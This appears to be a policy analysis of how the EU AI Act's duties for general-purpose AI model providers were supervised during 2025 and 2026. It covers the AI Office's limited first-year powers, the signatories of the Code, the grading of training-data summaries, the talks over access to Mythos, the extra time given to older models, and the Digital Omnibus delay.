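A company that read only the answers on the Code could conclude that the Office would overlook breaches of the law itself for a year, but from the answers on signing it could expect only some patience with the Code. The Commission can choose not to pursue a breach, but it can't suspend duties that the legislators put in the Act. It said in the guidelines that those duties still applied despite the lack of enforcement, and that it would enforce all of them with fines from August 2026.

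Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, which only harmonised European standards can do. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter. Signatories gained what the Commission called "increased trust", and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

The Commission warned companies that did not sign the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office would know less about how they worked. But the Office could not make a binding request of either kind until August 2026, so the main disadvantage of not signing would not take effect during the first year.

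The Office could not fine signatories or other companies during the year, and signatories had promised to send it detailed safety documents, which invites scrutiny. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, therefore overstated the difference between the two groups when it described a potential two-tier system in which only signatories were shielded from scrutiny for a year. It also dated the end of the grace period to 2 August 2025, a year too early.

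### What the Office could legally do

Several duties in Chapter V required companies to contact the Office or respond to it. Notification was probably the most useful, because it was often due before training began, so the Office learned which models were coming. But the companies made the compute estimates themselves, and if the Office doubted an estimate, it could not demand the records behind it.

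The Commission could also reject a company's argument that its model was not among the most advanced, or designate a model that a company had failed to report. But it had to rely on public information and whatever the company volunteered, without formal alerts from the scientific panel. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that the Commission had not yet designated a model by mid-May. It had little reason to designate models above the compute threshold, because the Act already presumes that they carry systemic risk. A designation would have added duties without giving the Office any means of enforcing them.

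Incident reporting had a similar weakness. Once a provider had reported a serious incident, the Office could ask questions and suggest a remedy, but it could not require an answer or restrict the model. It also had no way to search for incidents that a company had not reported.

Article 53(1)(a) came closest to giving the Office a right to documents. It requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Office "upon request", so a provider that refused would arguably have breached the Act. But the duty covers only the documentation the Act prescribes, which doesn't include internal correspondence or the model itself.

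Under Article 53(3), providers must also cooperate with the Commission as necessary "in the exercise of their competences and powers". Despite the broad wording, the reach of this duty in the first year depended on which competences the Commission already had. A provider could have argued that it owed cooperation only on matters such as notification and designation, and the Office could have replied that supervising models was its general task. The provider would have had the better argument, because the Commission's exclusive competence to supervise and enforce Chapter V is in Chapter IX, along with the delayed powers.

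Nothing in Chapter V specifically required a company to let the Office test its model. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office could engage informally with providers before August 2026 and could compel them after that date.

The approaching date gave the Office some leverage, because a company that ignored officials in the autumn of 2025 would face the same officials a year later, when they could fine it. Companies therefore had good reason to start early on work that takes many months, such as building a process for assessing risks, but much less reason to publish early a document they could prepare privately and release in July 2026.

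### Technical compliance dialogues

The Office's main tool in the first year was the technical compliance dialogue, an informal exchange with a provider about how it meets its duties. The Office has held these dialogues since 2025 to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They mainly concern the most advanced models. The two sides can discuss the notifications, incident reports and safety documents that providers send the Office.

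The Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. It said that the Office would continue them after August 2026 and "if anything, intensify" them. The Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

These talks differ from the "structured dialogue" in Articles 92 and 93 of the Act, which the Commission may open before it demands access to a model or orders a company to take measures. As Christoph explains, if a company offers a commitment in a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding. A promise made in a technical compliance dialogue isn't legally binding, so the company can drop it as long as it still meets its duties under the Act.

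Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

The Commission's account of the dialogues gives no figures and no example of a company that changed its practice as a result. The Commission has good reasons for discretion, because the talks can cover unreleased models and weaknesses in a company's security. Companies may also have spoken more freely in a year when the Office could not fine them for what it learned. But the secrecy means that outsiders cannot independently check the results.

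Staffing limited what the Office could do with the information it received. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, cites an April 2026 Politico report that officials inside the Office thought it was understaffed and did not have enough authority to respond to a major crisis.

### Who signed the Code

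In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Radel-Cormann had counted more than 25 signatories in 2025. The Commission doesn't explain the difference, but companies may withdraw their signatures at any time.

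xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show in some other way that it meets its duties on documentation and copyright. Meta declined to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, is on the list.

This was a good result for the AI Office, since the signatories included most of the companies outside China that train the most capable models. But a signature shows only that a company intends to follow the Code. To find out what companies did, researchers had to look at what the companies published.

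### Training summaries

The duty to publish a summary of training data is the easiest for outsiders to check, because providers share most of the other documents confidentially. Providers had to publish the summary for any new model on the day they released it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral with its 3-series models in early December. All three companies had signed the Code. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary by the European policy organisation Open Future, set out everything the companies had published about the models' training data. OpenAI had written one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. Google and Mistral had each written a short passage. None of the three named a public dataset or a website,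 although the AI Office's template calls for both.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that what it describes as an exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. It also presents a scoring method with 242 checks, some for the document as a whole and the rest for particular parts of the template, including 46 on scraped data. The method produces one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it).

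The same researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four of the five summaries passed. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the open model Apertus, clearly met the Act's standard. Only Microsoft's summary for one of its Phi models failed. In early March they still had nothing to assess from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They concluded that large companies could do what small open-source teams had already done.

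The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the count. It publishes its figures in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and in a regularly updated tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Date | Summaries found | Models that appeared to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | No count |
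| 7 August 2026 | 39 | About 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The number of summaries rose almost eightfold between January and the first week of enforcement. Google and Mistral were among the companies that caught up. The tracker now includes summaries for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, two of the models that Open Future had criticised. The later increase is harder to interpret because some of the 80 summaries cover older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-2, that have until August 2027 to comply.

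In August the AI Accountability Lab gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Some used noncommittal language, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

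These grades reflect the lab's reading of the Act and the template, and a C is not a finding that a company broke the law. The list of missing summaries is also preliminary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab accepts that a single summary might be enough if Sol is built on Luna. It is harder to explain why the lab still could not find a summary in December 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's video model Sora 2, both released in the autumn of 2025.

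Signing the Code seems to have made little difference to these grades. In the AI Accountability Lab's December table, summaries from Anthropic, which signed, and from Meta and ByteDance, which did not, mostly got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to smaller developers, many of which publish their models openly. Some of these, including Pleias and Bria AI, had signed, while Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative are not on the list of signatories. Developers that were already open about their data had less to lose by filling in the form properly.

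### Safety documents

Outsiders know less about how companies met the safety duties, because signatories send their Model Reports and safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test and control their most capable models, to the Office confidentially. The best public evidence is the number of companies with a safety framework. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025.

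This is consistent with the Act having an effect, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published the first of these policies in 2023, before the Act became law, and other companies followed after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, notes that legislators now draw on such policies, so the policies and the law may be influencing each other. The assessment uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, so it doesn't measure compliance with the Act.

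A published framework is also weak evidence of what a company does in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Cybersecurity is a legal duty for models with systemic risk, and it was also the Commission's example of a measure that signatories might need more time to implement. It would have been the most valuable thing for the Office to examine in the first year, and only the companies could tell the Office how much progress they had made.

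### The talks over Mythos and OpenAI's cybersecurity models

In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, but had no legal power to demand it. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave a preview version to a small group of mainly American companies and some government agencies, so that they could repair their software first. European banks and authorities worried that others would use such a model to attack systems they had not been able to test.

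The Commission first relied on the Code, which Anthropic had signed. In mid-April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that signatories had to assess and mitigate risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). This avoided a difficulty in the Act, under which a company's duties depend on whether it has placed a model on the EU market or plans to. But a commitment to assess risks does not oblige a company to let officials use the model.

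After weeks of talks between the AI Office and Anthropic, the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May that the Office still did not have access to Mythos. She hoped that Anthropic, as a signatory, would take all the necessary precautions before releasing the model to the public. LaCasse reports that Anthropic had declined an invitation to meet the lawmakers, reportedly because of the short notice. Regnier pointed to August, when the Office's powers would start, and said that "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model.

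OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads the company's work with governments, had written to the Commission with the offer by 11 May. Schaefer reported that the offer extended to the AI Office, governments and businesses, and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Regnier welcomed the offer and said that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but that its talks with the two companies were at different stages.

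Anthropic could not decide alone, since the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Harry Law, a University of Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted only the best external testers, and that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while its British counterpart had a proven record.

Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission that weekend it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join its testing programme. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos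 model*.

Then, on 12 June, the US government issued a national security order suspending access to Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* called this the first real case of a long-feared "kill switch". According to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, the order applied to all foreign nationals and cut off ENISA, among others. Some organisations that already had the earlier preview kept access to it.

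On 10 September, three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received the model and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). It did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

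While supervision depended on developers' consent, the EU got quick access to a model when its developer wanted to offer it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to appear more helpful than Anthropic, which was under pressure at the time. The EU waited from April to September for access to Anthropic's model, and got it only after the Commission's enforcement powers had begun.

The evidence for crediting the new powers is thin. Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before they started, and much of the later delay followed the American order. Having the powers in the spring might not have solved the problem either. They let the Commission demand access to evaluate a model under the Act, whereas ENISA wanted it to help defend European systems. A company under an American export order would also have faced incompatible demands from two governments.

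### Whether dialogue built compliance or let providers wait

The first argument for dialogue is that the rules were new to both sides. Companies had received the final Code and guidelines only weeks before the duties applied, and the Office had to learn how the companies worked. More than 1,400 participants had contributed to the Code, and most of the leading developers then signed it. If the Office had begun with accusations, some of them might have withdrawn their signatures, which they are free to do. Christoph wants the Office to use its powers promptly but accepts that the collaborative phase "served its purpose". The Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models are implementing the Code.

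Critics reply that companies did what was convenient and put off the rest. Open Future suggested that they were "buying time", each waiting for someone else to publish the first complete training summary. Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that companies were exploiting the year without enforcement. The dates support the critics, since the leading developers had published almost nothing after seven months, but many of their summaries had appeared by the first week in which the Commission could fine them.

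The late template explains some of the delay in the autumn of 2025, but not a delay that lasted until the following March, by which time much smaller teams had finished. The promise of patience towards signatories is not a good excuse either, because it covered commitments under the Code that companies had not yet implemented, and the summary is a separate legal duty with its own mandatory template. Signatories may, however, have read the promise not to "reproach" them more broadly.

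The Commission's initial lack of enforcement powers can't fully explain why the summaries were vague, because they remained vague after those powers began in August 2026. Companies also had reason to withhold details because a full list of scraped websites could help copyright owners sue them, whether or not the Commission could enforce the rules. Open Future suggests another reason, which is that complete summaries would show that the large developers all train on much the same data, namely everything publicly available.

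The critics have the stronger argument on training summaries. Dialogue may well have worked better for the safety duties, because developers already had their own reasons to test dangerous models and protect them from theft. Officials who asked for improvements were often asking companies to do more of what they had already chosen to do. Dialogue is much less likely to work where compliance exposes a company to lawsuits and brings it nothing in return. The Office could have said more publicly in those cases. It needed no new powers to publish a list of new models without a training summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues had shown by January 2026 that three people could compile most of the information.

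## Models released before August 2025

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027, according to the consolidated text on Eduverse. This extension applies to each model separately. A company that released one model in June 2025 and another that October has had to comply for the second since its release, but has until August 2027 for the first.

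Providers do not have to start work before 2027, although the words "necessary steps" could suggest that they do. Article 111(3) sets no intermediate deadline, so a provider that does everything in July 2027 still complies.

The extra time also covers the Act's safety duties. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out before the cut-off, so their providers did not yet have to meet those duties for these models in August 2025.

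### What the Commission concedes to older models

The Commission accepts in its guidelines that providers of older models "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline, PPC Land reports. The hardest part is documenting past data collection. The template for the training summary includes a list of the top 10% of scraped domain names, ranked by how much content the provider took from each. A company can log this as it collects new data, but it may not have the records for data it collected years ago. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI dates its web crawling from about 2018, seven years before the template existed.

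The Commission therefore does not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data in three situations, which BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* sets out:

- the provider cannot do so for actions it took in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would place a disproportionate burden on the provider.

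In return, the provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its training summary. The summary is public, so an author could learn from it why the provider kept no list of the websites it scraped in 2021. According to Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025), the April 2025 draft of the guidelines only recognised the difficulties and promised a collaborative approach.

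The Commission's concession on retraining is small, because Article 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to retrain a model. It mainly addresses the worry that a copyright policy adopted in 2027 would oblige a company to remove works whose owners had opted out years earlier. The allowance for missing records matters more, since the summary is otherwise mandatory, but it is also easier to abuse. The Commission has not said how much work counts as disproportionate, so providers will decide that first, and the AI Office can check their decisions only after they publish their summaries.

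These concessions have limits. A company that kept training an older model in 2026 had known the template since July 2025, so it could hardly justify having no records of the new data. The concessions also don't remove the safety duties, and a provider can test an old model for dangerous capabilities without knowing what was in its training data. The European Commission states that the guidelines apply "solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws", so an author can still sue over copying in 2021, whatever the provider writes in its summary.

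### Why an update does not end the extra time

Under Article 111(2), by contrast, a high-risk AI system that is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption has no time limit, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 111(3) sets a fixed end date and, unlike the rule for high-risk systems, has no trigger based on changes to the model. An older model must comply by August 2027 even if its provider never changes it. Until then, the provider can make any changes without losing the extra time, as long as it remains the same model. Developers update models so often that a trigger like the one for high-risk systems would have ended the extra time for many of them within months.

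The deadline for an updated model therefore depends on whether the update counts as a new model or a later stage of the old one. The Act has no test for this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model through all the work its provider does on it after the large pre-training run.

Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) says that a provider that modifies an older model after 2 August 2025 has a good argument for keeping the extra time, but that a new large pre-training run creates a new model, to which the duties apply at once. The law firm adds that the guidelines do not resolve every case and advises companies to weigh all the available guidance.

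The Commission had considered a stricter test in its earlier working documents. According to Clifford Chance, a provider that used more than a third of the original training compute to modify its own model would have created a distinct model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that each distinct model would have needed its own documentation and, where relevant, systemic risk assessment, while for smaller changes, which produced only a new version, the provider would have updated the existing documents.

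The final test is simpler to apply than the stricter one. A large pre-training run is a major project with a known start date, so a provider can easily tell whether it has done one. Under the stricter test, a provider would have had to keep a running total for each model and might have exceeded the threshold partway through a series of routine updates.

The drawback of the Commission's test is that it gives the most extra time to updates made without a new pre-training run, even though safety testing ought to catch such updates. Pre-training is no longer the only source of large gains in capability. Developers also improve models considerably through later training, for example by rewarding them for solving hard problems in mathematics and programming. This can make a model much better at finding security flaws.

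A court might not accept the test. Recital 97 of the Act mentions that developers may fine-tune models "into new models", and the European Commission writes that "not every" modification should count as creating a new model, which implies that some should. EU courts also tend to read exceptions narrowly, and Article 111(3) is one. However, if the Commission fined a provider for relying on its published reading, the provider could fairly object. In September 2026, Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* still described many of the issues most important to model providers as unclear.

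### When another company modifies the model

The Commission uses the one-third threshold to decide whether a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. According to Freshfields, if the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

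Clifford Chance concludes that a company that significantly changes another developer's older model after 2 August 2025 must follow the rules for its modified version without the extra time given to older models, though it expects difficulties in practice. On this reading, if the original developer and another company did the same training on the same older model in 2026, only the other company would have immediate duties.

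One reason to deny extra time to an outsider that modifies a model is that it has to document only the modification, which it made after the duties began, so it has no lost records to reconstruct. The same is true of any changes the original provider made to the model in 2026. The Commission could have asked original providers to document their recent training immediately and given them until 2027 only for the older training.

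### An example: Model A

Suppose a company released a language model, Model A, in the EU in May 2025. It has 250 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 12 trillion tokens. The formula in the guidelines gives:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

That makes Model A a model with systemic risk, and a third of its compute is 6 × 10^24 operations.

If the company leaves Model A unchanged, it must meet all its duties by 2 August 2027, including the safety duties.

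If the company trains Model A on another 6 trillion tokens of code and mathematics in 2026, it adds 9 × 10^24 operations, half the original compute. In the Commission's view, the result is still Model A, even if the company sells it under a new name, and the deadline is still August 2027. Under the stricter test that the Commission dropped, the company would have needed complete documentation on the day it released the update.

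The case is harder if the company starts from Model A's existing parameters and trains on 12 trillion tokens of new, general text. The guidelines, as quoted by Clifford Chance, describe a large pre-training run as a "foundational training run" that uses a large amount of data to build general capabilities. This run uses enough data and builds general capabilities, but it may not be "foundational" because it starts from a model that was already trained. The company would probably argue that it is continuing the old run, and the Commission could reasonably disagree.

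Outside companies will mostly make much smaller changes. A medical software firm that fine-tunes Model A on 20 billion tokens adds 3 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.2% of the original compute, so it does not become a provider. It would need to train on 4 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold.

| What happens to Model A in 2026 | Compute compared with the original | Who must comply, and when |
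|---|---|---|
| Its provider leaves it unchanged | None added | The provider, by 2 August 2027 |
| Its provider trains it on 6 trillion more tokens | 50% added | The provider, by 2 August 2027 |
| Its provider pre-trains a successor from scratch | A new run | The provider, at the successor's release at the latest |
| Another company fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens | 0.2% added | Only the original provider, by 2 August 2027 |
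| Another company trains it on 6 trillion more tokens | 50% added | The other company for its modification, without extra time; the original provider for Model A, by 2 August 2027 |

The fixed threshold can make a company a provider only because it lacks information that the original provider holds. For example, a company that trains Model A on 3 trillion tokens adds 4.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the original compute, so it should not become a provider. But if Model A's provider keeps its compute figure private and the company can't estimate it, the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the company exceeds.

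### GPT-5 and other models released near the cut-off

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* reported concerns about whether the model complied with the Act. An unsigned article, *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026), says that the news outlet Euractiv had raised the issue in August, and that GPT-5 had also appeared to lack a copyright policy.

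That article concludes from the release date alone that GPT-5 had no extra time, but under the Commission's guidelines this follows only if GPT-5 was a new model. If OpenAI built it on the pre-training run behind a model it already offered in the EU, GPT-5 was a later stage of that older model, and OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply.

In 2026, before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was willing to impose fines if necessary but was still assessing whether newer models had immediate obligations. The report did not name GPT-5. The Commission's own test had been public since July 2025, so it presumably lacked facts about how companies had trained the models.

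In its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that each "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". It adds that the information applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", using the Commission's concept of a lifecycle. By that account, OpenAI owed a summary for GPT-5.2 when it placed the model on the EU market on 11 December 2025. The published summary is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could impose fines.

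OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.2 doesn't show whether GPT-5 was a new model. The AI Accountability Lab's tracker lists no summary for GPT-5, but it doesn't include GPT-5 among the 46 models that appear to lack a required one. Based on the available documents, OpenAI may regard GPT-5 as a stage of an older model, or it may have failed to publish a summary.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August 2025, raises the same problem, and the tracker does list it as missing a summary. Its name suggests an update of Claude Opus 4, which came out that May. The AI Accountability Lab is right to count the summary as overdue if Anthropic pre-trained the model from scratch, but if Anthropic made it by training Opus 4 further, the company has until 2027 to publish the summary under the Commission's reading.

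The lab treats updates somewhat differently from the Commission. It expects separate summaries even for models built on the same base if they differ enough to be essentially separate models. It plans to treat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as separate in future, partly because both pose systemic risks. This approach is closer to the test the Commission dropped than to the one it adopted. Companies also draw the boundaries differently. Google has published single summaries for whole families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral have published separate ones for models within a family.

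Outsiders can't settle these disputes from names and release dates, because the answer depends on how the developer trained the model. The training summary covers this in a field called "model dependencies", where OpenAI made its statements. But a provider that considers its model an older one doesn't have to publish a summary until 2027, so this information is missing for the disputed models. The Commission could fix this by asking providers to publicly list the releases for which they claim extra time.

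### Whether the Commission can ask about an older model before August 2027

The Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 113 makes no exception for older models. Article 111(3) postpones the provider's obligations but doesn't mention these powers. Whether the Commission can use its powers on an older model probably depends on what information it is seeking.

The Commission's position is weakest if it wants the documents themselves. Under Article 91 it can demand technical documentation, training summaries and model reports, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. But the provider of an older model may not have written them yet and is not in breach for having waited. Article 91 also lets the Commission request further information it needs to assess compliance, but the provider could reply that there is no compliance to assess before August 2027.

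That reply wouldn't be enough if the Commission asked whether the model really is an older one. The Commission needs to know this to assess compliance, because it determines whether the provider already has duties. If a provider could avoid the question by claiming that its model was old, the Commission couldn't check the claim. The Commission could, for example, ask OpenAI when the large pre-training run for GPT-5 began and which earlier releases came from the same run.

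The Commission also has a good argument that it can evaluate an older model before the 2027 deadline if the model may be dangerous. Article 92 lets it evaluate models to investigate systemic risks at EU level, as well as to assess compliance, and a model from May 2025 can pose such a risk even if its documentation is not yet due. Article 111(3) postpones providers' "obligations" to 2027, and a provider might argue that these include giving the Commission access to its model. But the article reads more naturally as giving providers time to bring models into line with standing duties than as letting them ignore an individual demand with its own deadline.

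The Commission may not need to test these arguments soon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office still prefers to begin with an informal dialogue, where it can ask about an older model without proving that it has the power to demand answers. A company with newer models under supervision would have good reason to cooperate.

### What the deadline is worth when models are replaced quickly

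Two years is long compared with the time between releases of the largest commercial models. OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and published its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI describes none of the three as a modification of an earlier model. Every model that qualifies for extra time will be at least two years old by August 2027, and a company that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off before the deadline.

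Switching a model off may not end its provider's duties. Article 111(3) refers to models that "have been placed on the market", which is still true of a model after its provider withdraws it. Some duties, such as providing integration instructions to new customers, would make little sense after withdrawal, but the training summary would still be useful to an author whose work the company had copied. In enforcing these duties, the Commission would probably give priority to models still in use.

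Models that people can download stay in use longer because the provider can't recall the copies. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker listed summaries for twelve Microsoft models released before the cut-off, going back to Phi-1 from June 2023. Most were small models from the Phi series, but the list also included MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's adapted version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Hugging Face had published a summary for SmolLM3, which it released in July 2025. Both companies acted well before they had to, which suggests that the 2027 deadline is manageable for small models whose developers kept reasonable records. However, Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 received an F for usefulness, the only F in the tracker.

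The extra time most benefits a company that keeps building on a pre-training run from before August 2025. Under the Commission's interpretation, it can keep releasing improved versions until August 2027 without documenting them under the Act. A competitor that finished a similar run at the same time but first released its model in September 2025 has had to comply from the start. The advantage shrinks as the old run falls behind newer ones, so it probably matters more for cheap, specialised models than for the most advanced ones.

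Companies that build products on an older model may have to wait until August 2027 for the documentation that the Act requires its provider to give them. Under the original timetable, many suppliers of high-risk systems would have had to meet their own requirements a year before that. The Digital Omnibus moved their deadline to December 2027, so they should now receive the documentation four months before it.

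## Calls for delay and what the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025, a month before model providers' duties began, dozens of European business leaders asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed a narrower delay. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but did not change any dates for general-purpose models.

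### The campaign to "stop the clock"

On 1 July 2025, a group of European technology executives, founders and investors called for a pause to the AI Act until it was legally clear. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports that they complained about the late Code of Practice and cited Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson, who had argued that Europe could fall behind if it continued in these conditions. Verdict describes a letter, apparently the same appeal, in which more than 30 start-up founders and investors called the Act "a rushed ticking time bomb". The signatories feared that inconsistent rules across member states would favour well-funded American companies. That fear was misplaced for the duties of model providers, because only the Commission can enforce them.

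Two days later, a larger group published an open letter to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, put the number of companies at more than 40, and The Star (2025), in *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, counted 46 executives. The list on the initiative's website now has 58 names.

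The signatories wanted a two-year "clock-stop" for both the high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, and the duties of model providers, due in August 2025. They argued that companies needed time to implement the rules and the EU needed time to simplify them. They also objected that the model duties were about to begin even though the Code had not been published. If the EU had agreed, the model duties would have started in August 2027.

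Most of the signatories ran companies that use AI or build products on other companies' models. Mistral was one of the few that developed its own general-purpose models. A pause would have spared Mistral some work, but many of the others would have waited two more years for the documentation the Act requires their suppliers to provide.

The Commission answered on 4 July. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the deadlines were legal obligations and that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He was ruling out any grace period beyond the year without fines that the Act already gave providers.

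The Commission could not have granted the request alone, because only Parliament and the Council can change the dates in the Act. They had 29 days left, and the Omnibus later took them eight months. In July 2025 the Commission could at most have proposed a delay, which would probably have become law after the duties had begun. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was declining a general grace period "at this stage", which left open the possibility of one later.

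Opponents of a pause also wrote letters. A group of AI experts urged von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the Code. Catelijne Muller, a co-signatory quoted in ALLAI's *Open Letter*, rejected "the false narrative that regulation stifles innovation". On 9 July, European Digital Rights, the consumer organisation BEUC and more than 50 other organisations, experts and academics asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. According to Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), they feared that the announced "simplification" would weaken accountability and the protection of fundamental rights.

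### What the press reported and what the Commission proposed

In July 2025, the press was already covering milder options than a two-year pause. IAPP reported that the Commission was considering delaying implementation of the Code until the end of the year. Verdict reported that Commission officials and member states were discussing how to streamline the Act's timetable. Because the Code is voluntary, delaying it would not have delayed the Act's duties. The Commission later promised patience towards signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code, which had a similar effect to delaying it.

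On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the first version of the Digital Omnibus, a proposed regulation. In the explanatory memorandum, it noted that the duties for general-purpose models were "already applicable". It did not propose suspending them or changing the August 2026 start of its own enforcement powers.

For high-risk systems, the Commission proposed a trigger instead of a fixed date. It would first decide whether companies had enough support to comply, such as technical standards and guidelines. The rules would then apply after a transition period that depended on the type of system:

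- six months for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or border control, and in any case from 2 December 2027;
- twelve months for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and in any case from 2 August 2028.

If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules for recruitment software would have applied that July.

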